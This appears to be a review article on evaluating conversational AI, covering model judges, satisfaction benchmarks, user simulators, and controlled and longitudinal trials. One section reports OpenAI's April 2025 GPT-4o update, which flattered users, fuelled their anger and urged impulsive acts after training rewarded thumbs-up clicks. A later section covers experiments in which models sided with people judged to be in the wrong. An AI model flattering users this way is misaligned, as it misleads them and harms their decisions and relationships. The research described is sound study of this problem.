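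One published example shows what the scales can miss. A user is shopping for a car, and the assistant has asked what size. In the next reply, the writer mentions that the Ford F-150 is among the best-selling trucks and asks whether the user has test-driven one. The model's reply instead contains questions about what the truck is for, how many people it must carry, the budget and several other things. One annotator gave the model's reply the lowest mark on all three scales, including "not a reasonable continuation".

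The annotator followed the rules, which allow raters to reject a reply for being too wordy, and six questions at once are a lot to answer. But the writer recommends a truck without knowing the user's budget or what the truck is for. A buyer who answered even two of the model's questions would probably get better advice. The example gives only one of the five annotators' marks, so the other four may have disagreed. Raters often disagreed, with an average agreement of 0.33 after correcting for chance.

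### A combined judge for UPHELD

Subasic and colleagues then looked for an automatic score that would match the raters. They tested 12 measures, including word overlap, similarity of embeddings and several model judges, and trained programs to combine them. They report that combining improved the correlation with human ratings by about 30%. The size of the gain depends heavily on the scale and on the comparison:

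| Correlation with raters | Best model judge | Best single measure | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Style | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

The gain over the best single measure is 9% for content and 49% for style, or about 30% on average. The gain over the best model judge alone is much larger.

When Subasic and colleagues applied the best combination to conversations from Chatbot Arena, its correlations fell to 0.23 for content and 0.04 for style. Another combination reached 0.49 and 0.54 there, but on UPHELD's content scale it scored below embedding similarity alone.

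The paper concludes that model judges are weak evaluators of longer conversations. Its results support a narrower claim, because they come mainly from asking how closely a reply matched the script. Embedding similarity measures exactly that, so its good performance is unsurprising. No single measure had a correlation above 0.17 with reasonableness, which is closer to what a user cares about. That may be partly because raters accepted most replies, which leaves little variation to predict.

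### Whether earlier turns make a reply worse

A low score late in a conversation may mean the model handles conversations badly, or only that the last request was hard. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, separate these two explanations by giving a model the same request twice, once alone and once at the end of a conversation. The earlier turns are on related topics, but the last request makes sense without them.

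GPT-4.1 judges the replies in two ways. First, it compares each reply with GPT-4's reply to the request alone, adjusting for length. Second, it compares the model's reply in the conversation with the same model's reply to the request alone. A win rate below 50% in the second comparison suggests the earlier turns made the replies worse.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4, in a conversation | Win rate against GPT-4, request alone | Win rate against its own standalone reply |
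|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 83.5% | 88.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1% | 83.5% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.2% | 68.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 48.9% | 49.7% | 53.2% |

GPT-5 Chat did worse in conversations on both tests. GPT-5 Nano's replies in conversations did as well against GPT-4 as its standalone replies did, but clearly lost when compared directly with those standalone replies. Length may explain the difference, since only the comparison with GPT-4 adjusts for it. A reply late in a conversation can reasonably be shorter because earlier replies have covered some of the material, and a judge may prefer the longer standalone reply.

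Training can reduce the gap. When Graf and colleagues trained an early version of the small model Olmo 3 on 10,000 artificial conversations, its win rate against its own standalone replies rose from 30.1% to 42.9%.

TurnWise keeps the conversation fixed and uses GPT-4 to write the model's earlier replies. This makes the comparison fair but removes much of what makes a conversation useful. The evaluated model can answer the last request without using anything the user said earlier, and it never chooses a question to ask, so it can't get credit for asking good ones about the role-playing game.

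### Predicting one person's satisfaction

None of these scores accounts for who is asking. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 turns that 90 users rated from 1 to 5 during their own conversations. The conversations were in Chinese, and the users, many of them students, were planning recipes, gifts, trips or how to learn a skill.

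Wang and colleagues built a judge that reads how a user rated conversations on the other kinds of task. It writes a short description of that user, including what usually separates a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5, and uses it to predict the user's rating of each new turn. A program then adjusts the predictions to fit the spread of the user's past ratings. The adjusted predictions had a correlation of 0.36 with the real ratings, compared with 0.21 for the best judge that had no information about the user. Both judges used the small model Qwen3-8B, and a stronger model did somewhat better in a smaller test.

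Part of the improvement may come from knowing how generously each user rates rather than what they like. A much simpler method, predicting each rating from the user's scores for similar past turns, reached 0.33. But the full judge was better at finding turns that left users dissatisfied, with an F1 score of 0.37 to the simpler method's 0.24. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

The judge then scores models on a benchmark called PersTurnBench. A model writes a new reply at each of 300 points in the recorded conversations, and the judge predicts how the original user would have rated it. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge's predictions have a correlation of 0.36 with real ratings and explain only about 13% of their variation, so a bias in the judge could affect that order. The original user also never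 sees the new reply, so the benchmark can't show what they would have said next. Wang and colleagues recommend using it to screen models before a study with real users, but say it can't replace one.

### What users do

Developers with a working product have another source of evidence, because their users leave traces of satisfaction all the time. Each of these signals mixes up at least two things:

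| Signal | It may mean | It may also mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | The reply was useful | The reply was flattering |
| Thumbs down | The reply was wrong | The reply was right but unwelcome |
| Rephrasing a request | The model misunderstood | The reply helped the user see what they wanted |
| Leaving in the middle | The user gave up | The user had what they needed |
| Coming back the next day | The last conversation helped | The problem is still there |

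Thumbs ratings also come only from users who click, and they may differ from those who don't. Leaving is especially hard to interpret. A user who stops typing because friends are at the door and one who stops because the first reply suggested the perfect game produce logs that look the same. A developer could ask a random sample of users why they left, though this would annoy some of them.

Users' messages are more informative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) looked for feedback in users' ordinary messages, such as a complaint or a correction. The researchers marked every message after the first in 109 real conversations. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, but users who gave up early never wrote those messages. The researchers also tried using this feedback to improve a model, with mixed results.

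A user's complaint can contain information that a judge has no other way to get. If a user answers a suggestion with "we played that last week", no judge could have known beforehand that the suggestion was bad. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues this by comparing revisions that use the user's feedback with revisions that use only the conversation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

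In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. Users had liked the update in testing, but it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

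OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. For this update, it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when considered alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the reward based on user clicks probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

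Before release, the new model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are prepared tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used it.

Some of the expert testers who talk to each new OpenAI model before release warned that this one felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks didn't test for it. The company had to choose between the numbers and the testers' impressions, and it released the model because users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI now calls this the wrong decision.

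The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had helped to train the model, were also among the test's measures. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will get good ratings in both training and the test.

The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. User feedback had helped cause the problem, but it also helped reveal it, though OpenAI doesn't say which kinds of feedback were useful.

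OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks and give more weight to the experts' hands-on testing. It also promised to block a release over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests looked good, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The early trials with volunteers might reveal such changes, but only if they last long enough.

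### How people rate flattering advice

We can't tell from OpenAI's account how much flattery raises ratings, because several things changed at once. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with 2,405 people in three experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

The researchers first measured how often replies from 11 models approved of what users had done. One set of tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models' replies sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes GPT-4o's reply to somebody who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins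 unfortunate.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined that they were the person in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. The table compares the approving replies with the disapproving ones, for the first imagined-conflict experiment and the live one:

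| Measure | Imagined conflicts | Participants' own conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

The other experiment with imagined conflicts gave similar results, with a gap in rated quality of up to 15%. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

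In the live experiment, users rated the approving model's quality 0.46 points higher than the other model's on a 7-point scale. If ratings follow bell curves, the margin of error implies about a 59% chance that a randomly chosen user of the approving model would rate it higher than a randomly chosen user of the other model would rate that one. An A/B test with thousands of users would easily detect even this modest preference. Asking people to watch for flattery might not help much, since participants often described the approving models as objective, fair or honest.

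In the live experiment in their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People may have rated the second version lower because it was unfair. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

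This matters most for the participants' own conflicts, which Cheng and colleagues deliberately kept ambiguous. Some participants had probably done nothing wrong, and they could sensibly become less willing to apologise in response to good advice. The imagined conflicts are stronger evidence of harm because the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. However, the forum's verdict reflects its members' values.

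The experiments also measured only what people wrote or intended immediately afterwards. They don't show how many of the 800 participants later made peace with the other person, or how many went back to the model for advice.

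## Live tests with people and with simulated users

A model's reply affects what the user says next, so a full test of conversation needs a user who can react. That user can be a person or a user simulator, which is a language model that plays the user. Simulators avoid the time and expense of recruiting people, but they may not behave like people.

### Why replaying a conversation isn't enough

Many tests of how models converse use a stored conversation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes how WildBench, the benchmark with a checklist for each task, does this. The tested model receives the conversation up to the user's last request and writes only the final reply. Another model wrote the earlier replies, and the user was responding to those.

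Suppose a user in a stored conversation asked for a role-playing game, got three suggestions, and replied, "the second one, but less gloomy". A new model might answer the first request by asking how many people will play. If a program then sent the user's stored reply, "the second one" would make no sense. WildBench avoids this by keeping the old model's suggestions in the conversation, but then, as in TurnWise, the conversation never includes the new model's question.

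The same problem affects agents that build things such as web apps. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new agent may build something different, so the stored session can't determine what the user should say about it. A good simulated user would keep the original user's goals and constraints but respond to the new work.

### People alone, the model alone and both together

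A live test can compare the results of people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. If people do better with the model than without it, the model helps them. If they do worse with it than the model does alone, they aren't getting the full benefit of its ability. For an open-ended task such as designing a game, experts could rate the results without knowing who or what produced them.

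In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. These questions have right answers, so the researchers could mark all three conditions with the same key. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine while chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. A randomly chosen half of the participants tried each of those nine questions alone first. Everyone earned $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer. The dataset contains 7,336 conversations, including some from pilot studies, and the main results come from a study of 650 people.

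Chang and colleagues also asked each model each question 50 times without a user. When the models had to answer with a single letter, as many benchmarks require, their accuracy differed from that of people using them by 21 percentage points on average. When the models could answer freely, the difference fell to 10 points, so about half of the original difference came from the answer format.

The models' accuracy when they answered alone was also a poor guide to which questions people would get right with their help. For free answers, the correlation across questions was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that, even with so few people per question, it would have been at least 0.88 if the model had done equally well with and without a user. GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama when each answered alone, but its users were only 9 points more accurate than Llama's,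 or 5 points if they had tried the question first.

GPT-4o classified the conversations to help explain these differences. Users copied the question almost exactly, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of them. In the others, users left out information or asked a related but different question. GPT-4o answered some questions correctly in all 50 attempts without a user, yet some people who used it got those questions wrong. It gave the right answer in only 36% of those failed conversations, so most of these users hadn't simply ignored a correct answer.

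People using Llama were more accurate than the model alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. People who tried a question before using a chatbot went on to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. The chatbots therefore helped people overall, even though the models' scores when tested alone were poor predictors of how people did with them.

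The participants had not chosen the questions, and may have cared less about them than someone with a real problem would. They could also copy a complete question from the screen. Someone who is unsure whether to change jobs has no such text, so the gap between model and user could be larger in open-ended conversations.

### A trial of medical self-assessment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two scenarios about a patient at home. For each one, they chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

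The researchers assigned participants at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the models the complete scenarios without a user:

| Model | Chose the best action, alone | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to users |
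|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Whichever of the three models they used, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best action about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If chatbot users named one in about a third of responses, the control group's rate would be about 47%.

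Users often didn't tell the models enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of these the user never mentioned any further symptoms. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

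On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases alone and in 69% of conversations with users, but at most 34.5% of users' final answers included one. The larger drop therefore came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Part of the drop may also come from the scoring, which favoured longer lists because it accepted an answer if any listed condition was relevant.

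The participants were not ill, and a real patient can notice a symptom that no text describes. The trial ran in late 2024, and current models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues think newer models would do better on medical benchmarks but aren't sure that users would benefit. The failures they describe also suggest that models should ask about symptoms, as doctors do, rather than expect patients to know which ones matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors reached the final diagnosis in 66 cases after reading the referral letter and asking about the patient's history. The paper recommends testing whether models ask the key questions first.

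*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) reports on Google's trial of this approach with patients preparing for an appointment. In 866 conversations, 802 US adults used either an ordinary chatbot or one that gathered information in a set order and helped them prepare questions. Both used the same language model, and the structured version helped more. Because the control group also had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either was better than preparing without AI. Clinicians' scores for the conversations did not correlate significantly with the participants' own, so neither set of scores can replace the other.

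### How a user simulator works

Because such trials are expensive, many researchers replace the person with a second language model. A typical test works like this:

1. The researcher writes a goal for the simulated user and any facts the user should know, such as an order number. The assistant doesn't see these instructions.
2. The simulator writes an opening message.
3. The assistant replies.
4. The simulator reads the conversation so far and either writes another message or ends the conversation.
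5. The last two steps repeat until the simulator stops or reaches a limit. A program, a model judge or the simulator itself then scores the result.

The easiest way to make a simulator is to prompt an ordinary model to role-play a user. Another is to train a model on real conversations to write the user's messages. Chang and colleagues tried both. For the second, they turned each recorded conversation into several training examples and trained GPT-4o to produce the person's next message or final answer, given the question and the conversation so far.

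They trained this simulator on 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The table gives the correlation between predicted accuracy and the accuracy of real people using each chatbot:

| Method of prediction | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Prompted simulator | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulator trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

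The prompted simulator was a worse guide than using no simulated user, mainly because it didn't make the mistakes people make. Training helped a lot, though for Llama the result was only slightly better than testing the model alone. The trained simulator had learned from people answering the same kinds of questions, so it might do worse on other tasks.

Bean and colleagues had similar trouble when they ran 300 conversations with GPT-4o acting as a patient with no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did. Their success in each scenario was only weakly related to real participants' success in choosing an action, and unrelated to real participants' success in naming conditions. Their choices also varied much less than real participants' did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all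 ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

### Real and simulated customers

The τ-bench benchmark uses simulated customers to test customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The people and the simulators all talked to the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

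They combined the comparisons into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, the plain average of six parts. This is how DeepSeek V3.1, the best simulator, compares with people:

| Part | What it compares | DeepSeek V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | How much detail users give, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Doubt, certainty and questions | 74.5 | 88.0 |
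| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations and changes of approach | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Task outcomes | How often the agent succeeds | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | Users' answers to a survey | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | Average of the six parts | 76.0 | 92.7 |

People score below 100 because their figures compare separate groups of participants, who also differ from one another. Each of the first four parts averages several measures of behaviour. If M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one, the similarity is

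100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite words such as "please" or "sorry", compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a similarity of 47.6. For task outcomes, Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and average the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users across the levels, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. They subtract this average from 1 and multiply by 100. For ratings, they put every survey question on a scale from 0 to 1, average the difference between the simulator's answers and people's, and convert that average to a score in the same way.

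Simulators tended to make the agent's job easier. In one task, a man returning an air purifier typed little more than his name and postcode when asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, gave the agent what it needed and finished in three. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also complained less when something went wrong. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real customers. It completed more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

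Simulators also gave ratings that were too high. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance about 0.7 points higher than people did on a five-point scale, and rated it as much more human-like. But it gave slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

The benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one, often did not match people's judgments. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. Known errors in the benchmark may explain some of these mismatches, and a customer can also be satisfied without noticing that the agent changed the wrong order.

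It is hard to make a simulator behave more like a person by prompting it. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But it now expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

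The people in this study were role-playing, so they may have been more patient than customers with their own money at stake. Zhou and colleagues detected emotions and politeness by matching words, which misses sarcasm and much else. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order.

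### Faults that a similarity score can miss

A simulator can match people's average behaviour but still react differently in particular situations. For instance, it could be polite as often as people are but apologise when a real customer would complain. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) therefore compared real and simulated replies at the same points in conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after the assistant challenged their position and 8.2% of the time after it agreed with them. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

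That simulator reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it disputed 21% of the positions judged correct and 49% of those judged incorrect, while real users disputed 19% and 24%. It would therefore correct an assistant's mistakes more often than real users would. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude reacted to challenges and endorsements much as real users did, so a result from one simulator may not hold for others.

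Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested the scoring methods by planting ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work, pursuing the wrong goal or favouring one agent. Three earlier sets of measures each detected only five or six of the faults, and none detected the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranking. A simulated user that favours one company's agent could make that agent look best in every test.

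Their own measures detected all ten faults. This result was easier to achieve because they designed the measures after seeing where the other measures failed, and counted a fault as detected if any one measure fell reliably. They then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like the original users, so the best choice depends on what the researcher wants to learn.

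### Judging a simulator by the assistant it trains

Developers also use simulators to train assistants, which allows a more practical test of a simulator. If a simulator behaves enough like a person, training with it should make an assistant more useful to people. Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of the same assistant with different simulators and then having real people use each copy.

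The two main kinds of user simulator were both built from one model, Qwen2.5-14B. One was prompted to role-play a user, and the other was trained on real users' messages from WildChat. Each simulator talked to a separate copy of a small assistant for up to five exchanges, and that copy was then trained by reinforcement learning on scores from model judges. The simulator was the only difference in how the copies were trained.

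In the user study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. At each turn, they saw replies from two unnamed assistants and chose the one they preferred. These were the results:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with simulator fitted to real users, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
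| Trained with fitted simulator, against trained with role-playing one | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training the assistant with the role-playing simulator gave people no detectable benefit, although it had raised the assistant's scores in training. Suh and colleagues explain this by testing each assistant with both simulators. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored 88.5 out of 100 with that simulator but only 72.9 with the fitted one. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored 88.7 with the role-playing simulator and 82.5 with the fitted one. It did better with both because the simulated users in its training were vaguer and less predictable.

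The user study may understate the difference between assistants. After each choice, the conversation continued from the preferred reply, so both assistants next answered the same history. An assistant that had misunderstood the request then continued from the other's better reply, whereas in a separate conversation its mistake would have remained in the history.

On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator beat the untrained one 68.4% of the time. It also met more checklist items than the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator. The gap was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, but was not significant in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those subjects depends mostly on solving the problem, while creative writing depends more on following what the user wants. WildBench may favour the fitted simulator because its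 tasks also come from WildChat users, though not from the conversations used for training.

A larger fitted simulator produced a significantly better assistant, but a larger role-playing one didn't. All the assistants were small, though, with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Leading models are far more capable and may already handle vague requests well, so they could gain less from this training.

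A later study, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), gives these results only weak support. When the same judge provided the rewards, a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant met 39.8% of WildBench's checklist items after training with prompted simulators and 40.6% after training with fitted ones. Naous and colleagues also trained simulators to rate each reply before answering it. On 909 conversations that real users had rated, these simulators' average ratings correlated with the users' ratings at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted simulators.

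Simulators trained on real conversations can wander from the task they are supposed to simulate. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) addresses this with further training that rewards the simulator for conveying the information in its instructions and for producing conversations that a second model can't distinguish from real ones.

### Users who learn during the conversation

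An explanation that is useless in the second turn of a conversation may be useful by the sixth, because the user has learned more by then, but most simulators don't track what the user has learned. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulator that updates its user's knowledge after every reply.

A model breaks a reference answer into ideas and maps which ones a person must understand before others. Each idea has one of four states for the simulated user: unaware (0), struggling (1), partly understood (2) or well known (3). A simulated novice starts with few known ideas and a simulated expert with many. The simulated user can't mention ideas it is unaware of and makes mistakes with those it is struggling with.

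After each reply, a model labels every idea as well explained, mentioned briefly or absent. A good explanation moves an idea up one state, while a brief mention can only move it from unaware to struggling. The user can't fully grasp an idea without its prerequisites and learns less from a reply that contains too much new material. If s₀ is an idea's state at the start and s_T its state at the end, then

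knowledge gain = sum over all ideas of max(0, s_T − s₀)

KnowSim also measures how overloaded the user was and how well the explanations matched what the user was ready to learn.

To test the simulator, Lee and colleagues collected 705 sessions in which people with different levels of knowledge discussed mathematics problems or specialist questions with various assistants. They compared pairs of assistants for which people's results or ratings differed clearly. Simulated and human sessions favoured the same assistant in 27 of 37 comparisons for mathematics (73%) and 26 of 35 for the specialist questions (74%), where guessing would give 50%. The simulator did best for novices, matching the human result in 23 of 25 comparisons, but did no better than chance for people with intermediate knowledge of mathematics.

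Tracking knowledge may not be the main reason for this success. On interaction quality, the only measure that simpler simulators could also produce, KnowSim agreed with people in 17 of 22 comparisons (77%), while a simulator with a fixed profile agreed in 16 (73%).

Lee and colleagues then used KnowSim to compare nine assistants, and the best one depended on the user. Novices gained the most knowledge with DeepSeek V4, 15.5 points, but it also overloaded them more than almost any other model. They gained 13.2 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which overloaded them the least. Gemini also ranked first overall for advanced users. These users had little left to learn and gained only 0.3 to 0.7 points whichever assistant they used, so differences in their knowledge gain mean little.

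KnowSim needs a reference text that covers what the user should understand. Such a text exists for a mathematics problem, but not for a game that somebody is still inventing. The simulated user also never gets bored or forgets anything during the session, so the simulation can't show how much a real user would remember a week later.

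## Following users for weeks or months

A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly over weeks or months. It can show whether a user ever used the ideas she got from a model, whether its advice worked, and whether she got better or worse at coming up with ideas herself. Ratings collected at the end of a conversation can't show any of this and may be misleading, as when OpenAI's test users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

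A one-day study may find a real benefit but miss that it fades over time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that tried to form a relationship with the user and AI that avoided one. People felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive with the relationship-seeking version, but this difference shrank over repeated sessions, and their well-being didn't improve in the long run.

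### What a sound study needs

Things other than the assistant also change over several weeks, so a researcher needs safeguards against several errors:

| Part of the design | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Baseline: measure everyone before the assistant arrives | Mistaking an old difference between people for an effect |
| Random assignment | Comparing enthusiasts who chose the assistant with people who didn't |
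| Comparison group, followed over the same weeks | Crediting the assistant with changes due to practice or the season |
| Outcomes fixed in advance | Measuring many things and reporting the one that improved by luck |
| Tracking of dropouts | Judging the assistant only by the people who liked it enough to stay |

A study that tests many outcomes can easily find an effect by luck. If an assistant has no effect and a researcher tests 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant.

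Without a comparison group, researchers can easily mistake the effects of repeated use for those of personalisation. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some models had access to earlier conversations, some had a summary of the user's answers to a survey, and the comparison group's models had no information about the user. Changes in how close people felt to the model, and how useful they found it, came more from repeated use than from personalisation.

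### A business adviser in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested whether a model's advice helped small businesses make money. They recruited 640 Kenyan owners through Facebook advertisements that didn't mention AI, and surveyed them three times before the trial. They then gave 322 owners, chosen at random, access on WhatsApp to an adviser based on GPT-4. The other 318 got links to business training guides. The guides served as a placebo, because such guides rarely have any effect but the owners who got them still knew they had been offered help.

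Before the follow-up surveys began, Otis and colleagues registered their main outcome, an index of weekly and monthly revenue and profit. Four more surveys followed over about two months, and 97% of owners completed them all. The rate was this high partly because anyone who missed an early survey never entered the trial.

Figures in Otis and colleagues' appendix show why the study needed a comparison group. Average monthly profit rose 37% in the group with the adviser, from 19,010 to 25,987 Kenyan shillings, but it also rose 28% in the comparison group, from 20,097 to 25,699 shillings. On the main index, the adviser had no detectable effect on average.

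The average combined different effects on weaker and stronger businesses. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses were below the median at baseline did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those above it may have done over 15% better. The loss is statistically clearer than the gain, which has a p-value of 0.07. The researchers compared weak businesses that had the adviser with weak businesses that didn't, which matters because a business often recovers from a few bad months without help.

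Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. Otis and colleagues trained a program to predict which group an owner was in from their questions, and it did no better than guessing. But each owner received about two dozen suggestions, and the groups seem to have acted on different ones. Among weaker businesses, about 53% of those with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, compared with 41% of the comparison group. Price cuts and advertisements lose money unless they bring in enough extra sales. Stronger owners more often described changes specific to their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

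Otis and colleagues conclude that owners of stronger businesses were better at choosing and carrying out advice. This fits the earlier formula for picking from a list of ideas, in which a varied list is little help to someone who can't tell which ideas are good. The explanation is less certain than the main result because it comes from an exploratory analysis of owners' own descriptions, and business strength wasn't randomly assigned. Owners of weaker businesses, for example, may have recognised the better suggestions but lacked the money to try them.

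Gains were also uneven in *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 high-growth startups. Those told how other firms had reorganised their work around AI earned 1.9 times the revenue of the rest, with the largest gains among the top tenth of firms. The experiment tested advice about using AI, not advice from AI, but it also shows that an average may reveal little about a typical user.

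### Four weeks of ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied well-being by asking 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, making nine groups. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use.

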